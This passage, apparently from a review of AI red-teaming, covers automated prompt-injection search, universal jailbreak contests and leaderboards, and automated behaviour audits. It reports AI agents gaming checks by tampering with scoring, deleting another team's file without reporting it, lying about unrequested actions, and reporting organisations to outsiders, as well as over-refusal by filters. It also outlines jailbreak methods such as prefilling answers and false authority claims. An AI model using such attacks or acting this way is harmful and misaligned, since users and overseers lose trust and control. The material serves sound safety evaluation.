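Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, give a reason to distrust small differences between methods. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further. They targeted an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that could read files and email, browse the web and run commands. Over 28 runs, they varied the algorithm's settings, rewards and random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

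The seed had the largest effect on the number of findings. Two versions of the search ran with five seeds each, and a run produced anywhere from 0 to 16 findings. One version averaged 1.8 findings per run and the other 4.6, but the second had a standard deviation of 6.0, and neither was consistently better. These findings are only alarms, and 70 to 90 percent of them were false.

The study also reports that extra rewards for signs of progress towards a real attack cut the findings from 16 to 1. But that comparison used a single seed, the same one that had given the second version its 16 findings. A typical run without the extra rewards would also have produced far fewer than 16, so the result is weak evidence that the rewards did harm. The same caution applies to Tava's single runs.

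Bhatt and colleagues also compared a single enhanced agent with a group of three simpler agents that each searched differently. The single agent found five confirmed attacks, all of one type, while the group found two, each of a different type. These numbers are tiny, but larger groups showed a clearer pattern. Twenty agents with different seeds found four types of attack. A hundred agents raised the number of attacks to 54 but found no more types, so someone counting only attacks would have thought the search was still making progress.

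### The same attacker with two goals

The most direct comparison of exploiting with exploring comes from Google. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for prompt injections against AI agents. Its explorer proposes tests along untried routes, while its exploiter repairs near misses and tries to extend attacks that already work. The team counted a vulnerability as unique if no other success combined the same consequence, injection method and hiding place for the injected text.

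| Parts in use | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explorer only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiter had a slightly higher success rate than the explorer but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, partly because the exploiter on its own could work only on leads from an initial survey of the agent. The combined version may have run more tests than either, since each part could propose up to eight a round. But extra tests alone wouldn't explain why it also had the highest success rate.

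In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found a similar trade-off using a published list of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. Their attacker has two modes. The sweep mode tries a standard injection, then writes one new injection for each sub-technique and rewrites each one that fails up to three times, for at most 529 attempts. The exploiting mode repeatedly rewrites the standard injection. They tested the attacker against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on 949 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark.

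With the same 529 attempts per scenario, exploiting broke 67.0 percent of the scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques, while the sweep broke 42.9 percent using 31. In 99 percent of its successes, exploiting kept a technique from the standard injection. By the hundredth attempt, exploiting had found all 20 of its techniques, while the sweep had found 24 and went on to find more. The sweep's count of 31 is probably too low, because it stopped work on each scenario at the first success.

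Exploiting also depends on a good starting point. On a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, the standard injection succeeded in none. Rewriting it succeeded in 12, and the sweep succeeded in 14. That gap is too small to show which method is better, but exploiting no longer had an advantage.

The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from He and colleagues, who tested three defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the agent can recognise it. PI-Guard is a filter trained to detect injections. MELON runs the task again with the user's request masked and looks for actions the agent still takes.

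| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PI-Guard lowers the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removes the most vulnerabilities. The difference between 84 and 78 could be luck, given how much results can vary with the seed. But MELON hardly changes the success rate on AgentDojo while removing nearly a fifth of the vulnerabilities found across the two benchmarks. A developer who looked only at AgentDojo's success rate would miss this. All six injection methods that worked without a defence still worked against each of the three defences.

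Variety also matters when developers train the next model on the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added to a model's safety training a set of attacks that mostly followed two templates. Attacks from a family the model had not seen then succeeded 30.7 percent of the time instead of 25.7 percent.

But variety has a drawback, because a broad search puts little effort into any one technique. The same paper cites Google DeepMind tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't exploit it fully.

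### Searching for kinds of ordinary question

All of these programs search for attacks. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for categories of ordinary question that make a model misbehave. A category is a short description that fits many different queries, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

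A category generator, which is a language model, first writes a description of a category of queries. Rahn and colleagues trained it on public collections of real queries, such as WildChat, so that it would produce categories roughly as often as they occur in those collections. A query generator then writes realistic queries that fit the description, and the target model answers them. A scoring model estimates how badly each answer violates a given principle. A filter accounts for whether the query openly asked for bad behaviour, because the aim is to find failures that would surprise a user. The category's score combines the results for all its queries.

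The team tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, against 12 principles drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Two of the principles are that the assistant should not be sexist and should not encourage illegal behaviour.

They tried two search algorithms:

- Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category generator to produce higher-scoring categories. The query generator gets no such training, so the individual queries stay natural and varied. An attacker trained on individual prompts, like Tava's, has no such protection.
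- Query-category iteration keeps a pool of the highest-scoring queries found so far. A strong language model describes what they have in common, which gives a new category. The program then tries queries from random categories and from looser versions of the new one, with some of its conditions dropped, and adds the best to the pool.

The team compared both algorithms with a baseline that drew categories at random in their natural proportions. They liken this baseline to simulating a deployment, and it is close to operational testing. In every setting tested, both algorithms found higher-scoring categories than the baseline did with the same number of queries. Query-category iteration tended to improve faster than the other algorithm, especially when few queries were allowed.

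Some failures depended on a combination of conditions. A question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce answers about AI ruling over humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Other harmless-looking requests led to sexist names for university courses and enthusiastic recommendations of illegal goods. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models learn accidental associations from separate batches of training data. A tester who varied only the topic or only the language could easily miss such a failure.

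Users are much more likely to send queries from a given category than to repeat a single optimised prompt. If a category makes up a share w of all queries and the model fails on a share v of those, then N queries will produce about N × w × v failures. For example, if a category accounts for one query in 100,000, the model fails on 30 percent of them, and users send 10 million queries a day, there will be about 30 failures a day. An optimised prompt may work every time, but ordinary users will almost never type that exact string, so its w is practically zero unless somebody publishes it and others copy it.

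The search looks for a high v but leaves w unknown, so it doesn't measure this rate. Public chat collections may not resemble a particular company's traffic, and once reinforcement learning has changed the category generator, it no longer produces categories in natural proportions. The measured v is also a model's score, not a count of confirmed failures, and it is likely to be too high because the top-scoring category among many usually got there partly by luck.

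The highest-scoring category also doesn't necessarily cause the most failures. If adding a condition doubles v but makes the category ten times rarer, the narrower category scores higher but accounts for only a fifth as many failures. To estimate how often a category causes failures in deployment, a developer would have to measure how often it occurs in real traffic and test it again on fresh queries. Rahn and colleagues suggest building classifiers that flag such queries during deployment, which could measure the category's share of traffic.

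### Measuring variety on a common scale

Each of these experiments measures variety on its own scale, and a different scale could reverse a conclusion. In Tava's experiment, the average embedding distance between attacks fell by almost half in two of the three versions, but a measure based on shared three-word sequences showed almost no narrowing, staying within 4 percent of its starting value.

Attackers can also exploit a poor measure of diversity. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the attackers it studied could earn a reward for diversity by rewording a few strategies. Wang and colleagues avoided word and embedding measures because such measures may miss real differences in strategy. But their grid also reflects a choice about what to measure, as do the two axes in *Manifold of Failure*. A 19 percent gain on one grid therefore can't be compared with 31 of 34 techniques on a separate list.

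Damianakis and Psounis respond by applying one list of techniques to every attacker. A labelling model saw only the text of each successful injection, not which attacker wrote it. Their own attacker, the sweep, had worked from the same list, so they made two further checks. With 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep still covered the most techniques, 22.9 on average. The rival PIMiner, which uses a library of strategies, covered 20.4, and CtH, a rival trained by reinforcement learning, covered 16.5.

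The second check used embeddings and was less favourable to the sweep. Over all scenarios, PIMiner matched the sweep with one embedding model and beat it with another, though the sweep led on the scenarios that the standard injection had not broken. On the smaller benchmark, PIMiner and CtH showed more techniques than the sweep for the same number of successes, apparently because they combine several techniques in each injection. The sweep's lead therefore depends partly on the scale and the benchmark, and Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet tried a different list.

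Even a shared list would treat every technique as equally important, but real attackers favour some over others. The two researchers report that people attacking a live defence used fake formatting, disguised text and social pressure far more often than standard test sets do. A red team would need similar records of attacks on its own product to know which gaps in coverage matter most.

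## Published reports of attempts to break models

Companies, government institutes and independent testers have also tried to break commercial models with their full protections in place, and published the results. Most looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most requests in a forbidden domain such as biological weapons. A serious attacker would have many questions, and with a universal jailbreak would not need to find a new jailbreak for each one.

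### Thousands of hours against one filter

The AI company Anthropic has twice invited outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained to block dangerous requests and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first challenge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In that challenge, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

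That early filter also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and put it online for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to pass. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The looser filter may well have been weaker, but luck could also explain the difference. Kaur's analysis counts each participant as one trial. On that basis, if each of the 183 participants in the first challenge had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the probability that all of them would fail is (1 − 1/339)^183, or about 58 percent.

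*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against the constitutional classifiers, something nearly all of these people had failed to do. The only feedback it needed was whether the filter had blocked each attempt. It set off the filter many times during its search, so a company that watches for accounts with many blocked requests would have a good chance of catching it.

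The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find jailbreaks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The times show a difference between the two models that a record of whether each was broken would not. Still, seven hours is one working day for an expert, and the comparison covers only two models.

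### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026. The researchers accessed the models through the companies' developer APIs.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red teamer had put together.

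The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they tested it on the full set of 72. The team called it a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in any one domain.

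| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's combinations, 77 percent worked on Grok and 46 percent on Gemini, so an experienced attacker would need to try only a few.

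The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues treat them as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what an attacker would pay. Unlike the $58, the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because the search found nothing. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised it. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

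FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims more than the data support. It says that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. But a jailbreak counted if it worked in only one domain, most of those found at random did not work across several domains, and the full report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

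Even the zero for biology is uncertain, because the automated grader made errors. When team members checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the safe responses. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work about 98 percent of the time to be measured at 75 percent. In biology the grader missed 33 percent of the real jailbreaks, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67 percent on average, below 75 percent. In cyber, where the grader missed 11.4 percent, a true rate of about 84 percent would be enough.

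This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the strongest jailbreaks tend to produce full answers, which are easier to recognise. An older model, Grok 4.3, did have ten universal jailbreaks in biology under the same rules. The grader could still make biology look safer than cyber when it isn't. Its misses matter less for comparing Grok with Gemini, because it missed about the same share of jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

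The leaderboard also allows a small test of whether a broad search can predict where a skilled attacker will succeed. For Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of model and domain by how often the random combinations succeeded, then by how often the expert's did. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. The expert succeeded much more often than the random search, but mostly in the same places, so the random search had already found the weak points. However, both sets of attacks used the same building blocks, so the random search might not predict the success of someone with different techniques.

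### Two success rates for one model

How often a model complies with harmful requests can depend heavily on how it is tested. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, sent a Chinese model harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied 0.3 percent of the time when they asked directly, and up to 99.4 percent of the time when they also wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time.

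Both measurements are honest. The first describes someone who simply asks, and the second describes someone who knows the attack. If a share m of harmful requests came with the attack, the overall rate of compliance would be at most about

0.3% × (1 − m) + 99.4% × m

The result is 1.3 percent if one request in a hundred uses the attack, and about 50 percent if half do. Neither test measured m, the share of requests that use the attack, which could also rise quickly if somebody published the attack text.

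FAR.AI had found the same pattern in another Chinese model six months earlier. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, but that three attacks each succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain. The team used DeepSeek's official interface and recorded how long each attack took to prepare.

| Attack | Preparation time | Success rate |
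|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Opening of the answer written in advance | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest attack did slightly better than the others. Somebody had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes. The third attack needs an interface that lets customers write part of the model's answer, so a company could block it by removing that feature. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and DeepSeek can't repair the copies people already have.

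DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on a standard benchmark. The cloud company Ubicloud tested it with two well-known attack methods from a public test set and gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. A customer who saw only that score would have little reason to expect that a jailbreak copied from social media would work every time.

### Attackers who adapt

A basic weakness of fixed tests is that developers can prepare for them. A developer can train a model to resist a published set of attacks without making it much more resistant to new ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on the model's responses.

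*aiXamine* (2026) scored models against two collections of known jailbreaks (Jailbroken and Cipher) and against PAIR, which adapts by rewriting its prompts. Higher scores mean the model resisted more often.

| Model | Jailbroken | Cipher | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

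The five models score similarly on the known jailbreaks. Grok 4.1 scores higher than GPT-5 on both collections, but PAIR succeeds against it far more often. Qwen's score of 99 against PAIR does not show that it is the safest of the five, because PAIR is only one adaptive attack and another might find a weakness that PAIR does not test.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a prize contest with more than 500 participants beat every defence they faced.

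FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard because they would have cost too much to run on so many requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are especially useful against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore got their clean results on a test that excluded the attacks most likely to break them. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard for this reason, and says a model that passes is not necessarily secure.

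Large public competitions avoid some of these limits, because thousands of people bring their own ideas and can adapt as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, often with prompt injections. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 30, and every agent failed some of the time. Because participants were competing for prize money, that rate does not apply to ordinary work.

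Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now show how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 included results from a prompt-injection test built by Gray Swan, the security company that had hosted the competition. With the model's extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. When attackers made ten attempts, at least one succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases, and with a hundred attempts this rose to 63.0 percent.

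If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. This helps a developer decide where to work, and the single-attempt rate alone would not have shown it.

Microsoft's red team reviewed its own work in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) and concluded that simple attacks often work as well as or better than sophisticated ones. In one case, the team got past a model's safeguards by adding text to an image. In another, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component in the software around the model. A campaign that attacks only the model, as FAR.AI's did, would not find that kind of flaw.

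### How long a clean result lasts

Claude Fable 5 is a good test of whether a clean red-teaming result lasts, because several groups examined it within a few weeks. Before its release on June 9, 2026, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company added that somebody would probably find one eventually.

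Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around its safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The security researcher Katie Moussouris went further and denied that the finding was a jailbreak, according to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. In a separate dispute that month, the well-known jailbreaker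 Pliny the Liberator posted what he said was a bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic denied that his examples showed a real break of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling these findings minor, but they are consistent with the earlier finding of no universal jailbreaks, since a model can resist them all and still have many narrow weaknesses. The narrow weakness in this case was serious enough to take the product off the market for more than two weeks.

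Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The repair took less than three weeks, and the model became available again on July 1. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Widening that margin blocks more attacks but also causes more wrong refusals, which red teamers looking only for exploits would not count.

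FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so its clean result applies to the repaired version. In August, the security company F5 (2026) added Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 to its own ranking, with Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. FAR.AI and F5 used different methods but agreed on the best and worst of the models they both tested, so the order is less likely to depend on one set of attacks.

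After the launch, Anthropic also loosened one safeguard by rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to let more harmless requests through. That should make the model more useful, but earlier tests that found no problems no longer fully cover it. The 2025 challenge suggests that loosening a classifier can be risky, since somebody found a universal jailbreak for the looser classifier there within a week.

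FAR.AI's results for Grok show that a new version can fix one problem and leave others. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, all of them among the expert's combinations, while Grok 4.5 had none. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. If the developer had retested only biology, the new version would have looked like a clear improvement.

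Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best models to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic began using constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. The layers help because they fail in different ways. An attacker who gets a model to answer in code may get past a filter that checks only plain text, but a monitor that checks the model's reasoning or internal activity may still detect the subject.

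Developers can also learn from a particular tester. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes working with OpenAI to test and improve GPT-5's safeguards, which FAR.AI found stronger than those of an older model, o3. Red teaming should lead to such improvements, but they complicate later comparisons, because a company that has already fixed the problems FAR.AI found may do better in FAR.AI's next test than in one run by a tester it hasn't worked with.

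### What a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

"Jailbroken" can mean anything from a model explaining something that is already in textbooks to one helping with an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
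- breadth: how many different tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a real attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessors can raise but not lower.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak report can therefore become outdated as other tools improve, even if nobody repairs the model.

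Amazon's finding would presumably also get a 0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same. The government clearly judged the risk differently. The scale needs outside assessors because it will be used to rate the products of the company that drafted it.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures breadth and cost well, but not capability gain. Its graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct. The team built its scoring guides from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a response could score well by including what that model had said, even if it was wrong. The people who checked the graders were experienced red teamers, not chemists or biologists.

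A jailbroken model might also give worse answers than usual, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite recent work that found the tax disappears as models become more capable. Struppek and colleagues likewise found that a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. Neither result shows how much more a real attacker could do with a jailbroken model than with a search engine or a library. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who have the jailbroken model with people who don't.

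The danger also depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail. A joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 allowed it to help develop exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. An expensive jailbreak of one of those American models could therefore be more dangerous than a free jailbreak of Kimi K3.

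None of these campaigns estimates how many people would try to jailbreak a model. Price affects who attacks, but so do the risk of being caught and the availability of weaker models that comply more readily. A $58 jailbreak causes no harm if nobody wants to use it, and $14,000 may be cheap for a criminal group or a government. FAR.AI can count only its own attacks, but developers can see all the attacks on their models. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it could use those records to publish how many accounts try known attacks and how many succeed.

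## Published reports that map how models behave

Jailbreak reports show how hard it is to get forbidden help from a model. Other published tests cover a wider range of behaviour, from offensive remarks to cheating on a work task, and are meant to show when each occurs.

### A crowd with open instructions

In one of the first large studies, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant, and collected 38,961 attacks. The researchers instructed workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They gave a few example topics but let workers choose their own attacks, and deliberately did not define "harmful". After each message, workers saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, they rated their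 own success from 0 to 4.

The workers attacked the model, but nobody asked them to make an attack repeatable. The study was exploratory in its goal, which was to find out what kinds of harmful output the models would produce.

Workers did not know which of four types of model they were talking to. Each type came in three sizes.

| Type of model | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one example conversation | Baseline |
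| Prompted | Saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 responses, of which workers saw only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful | Hardest to attack |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained to earn high marks from the same scoring model | Harder to attack as it grew larger |

The last result appears only in the scoring model's ratings. By the workers' own ratings, size made no clear difference.

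Ganguli and colleagues thought rejection sampling did well partly because it produced evasive answers, which count as safe when measuring attack success rate. The prompted models' results surprised them, because the same prompt had made models less toxic in earlier tests with fixed questions. They suggested the fixed questions were less adversarial than people in a live conversation.

To see what the workers had tried, the researchers used a program that placed transcripts with similar meanings close together, then labelled the clusters by hand. Some clusters were predictable, such as attempts to get discriminatory remarks. Unexpected ones included a small cluster on animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to get misinformation. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. In a cluster of 916 attacks that asked for personal information,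 some of the addresses the model gave were invented.

The clusters show which kinds of attack the workers tried, so they can leave out some of the models' weaknesses. About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with different words. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some Python. Their own informal tests had also shown that the reinforcement-learning model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but none of the nearly 39,000 attacks in the released data used that approach.

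Raters also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, and the researchers compared their ratings with the attackers' own using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 for the same ratings reduced to yes or no. If raters call 35 percent of attacks successful, about the share the attackers claimed, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters agree about 77 percent of the time.

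### How an automated audit works

Reading tens of thousands of conversations is slow, and developers now give much of the work to language models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that has been part of its assessment of every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes a process with four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language that describes a scenario to test.
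2. An auditor, which is itself a language model, acts out the scenario with the target model. It plays the user and simulates the surroundings, so it can invent tools, make up their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else.
3. A judge, another language model, reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on traits such as deceiving the user.
4. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts, revise the seeds and run the audit again.

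For the telephone company's help desk, a seed might describe a customer who wants a refund that the company's documents don't mention. The auditor would play an increasingly impatient customer and fake the results when the model looked up the account. The judge would score whether the model invented a refund rule, and someone at the company would read the worst cases. If the model invented rules only after the third complaint, the company would learn what triggers the failure.

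Petri's auditor improvises, but only within situations that someone thought to write down. Petri is narrower in this way than the search described earlier, in which a program proposes the categories of ordinary questions.

Petri runs many scenarios and examines each fairly shallowly, while a companion tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has since combined the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will trust its results more. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

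### What audits and system cards have found

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for models that were current in January 2026. Two auditors each ran 181 seeds once on every target, and three judges from different companies scored each target's 362 transcripts. Newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and both rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse.

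The most informative result concerned Grok 4, which deceived users unusually often. When the researchers read its transcripts, they found that it repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. This pattern is more useful to a developer than a deception score, because curbing the unrequested actions might also remove many of the lies. These models have since been replaced. Anthropic also ran its own models and OpenAI's without extended reasoning to draw out more varied behaviour, so the scores may not match what users saw.

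In an earlier round of tests on 14 models, a model that believed it had found wrongdoing in an organisation several times tried to report it to outsiders. An exploit-seeking team would have had little reason to look for this behaviour. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* quotes the researchers' view that such reporting could in principle prevent serious harm, but is generally inappropriate for current systems because a confused model might leak private information. Whether such a report counts as a failure depends on whether the model was right, which is hard to settle when the auditor made up the organisation.

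System cards are most useful for comparing a model with the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the new model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. It was also slightly less safe on single requests, mainly those about illegal substances. It rarely refused harmless requests.

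When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the filters that protect it in ordinary use, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. Both results may well come from a general readiness to help with security work. A jailbreak report would include only the second result, and a developer who acted on that alone could easily make the model worse for honest security staff.

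Filters also change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's cybersecurity filters wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

A developer that writes its own system card also decides what to test. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models as a partial remedy, and The Decoder reports that Petri was part of the collaboration. A rival has less reason to overlook a weakness, and the developer has had less chance to train its model on the rival's scenarios. But two companies that build similar products may share blind spots.

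### Cheating in 25 scenarios

Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the prize competition for attacks on AI agents, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the check on its work without doing the job properly, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

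*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
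| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker's score of 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash is a plain average over the scenarios. Like the overall leak rate in the help-desk table, it depends on a mix that the testers chose, so it doesn't measure how often the model cheats on the work people give it.

Suppose one agent always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, while a second cheats in 8 percent of runs in every scenario. The first agent's average cheating rate is 4 percent, half the second's, so it looks more honest. But at a company where 30 percent of the work resembles that one scenario, the first agent would cheat 30 percent of the time and the second still only 8 percent.

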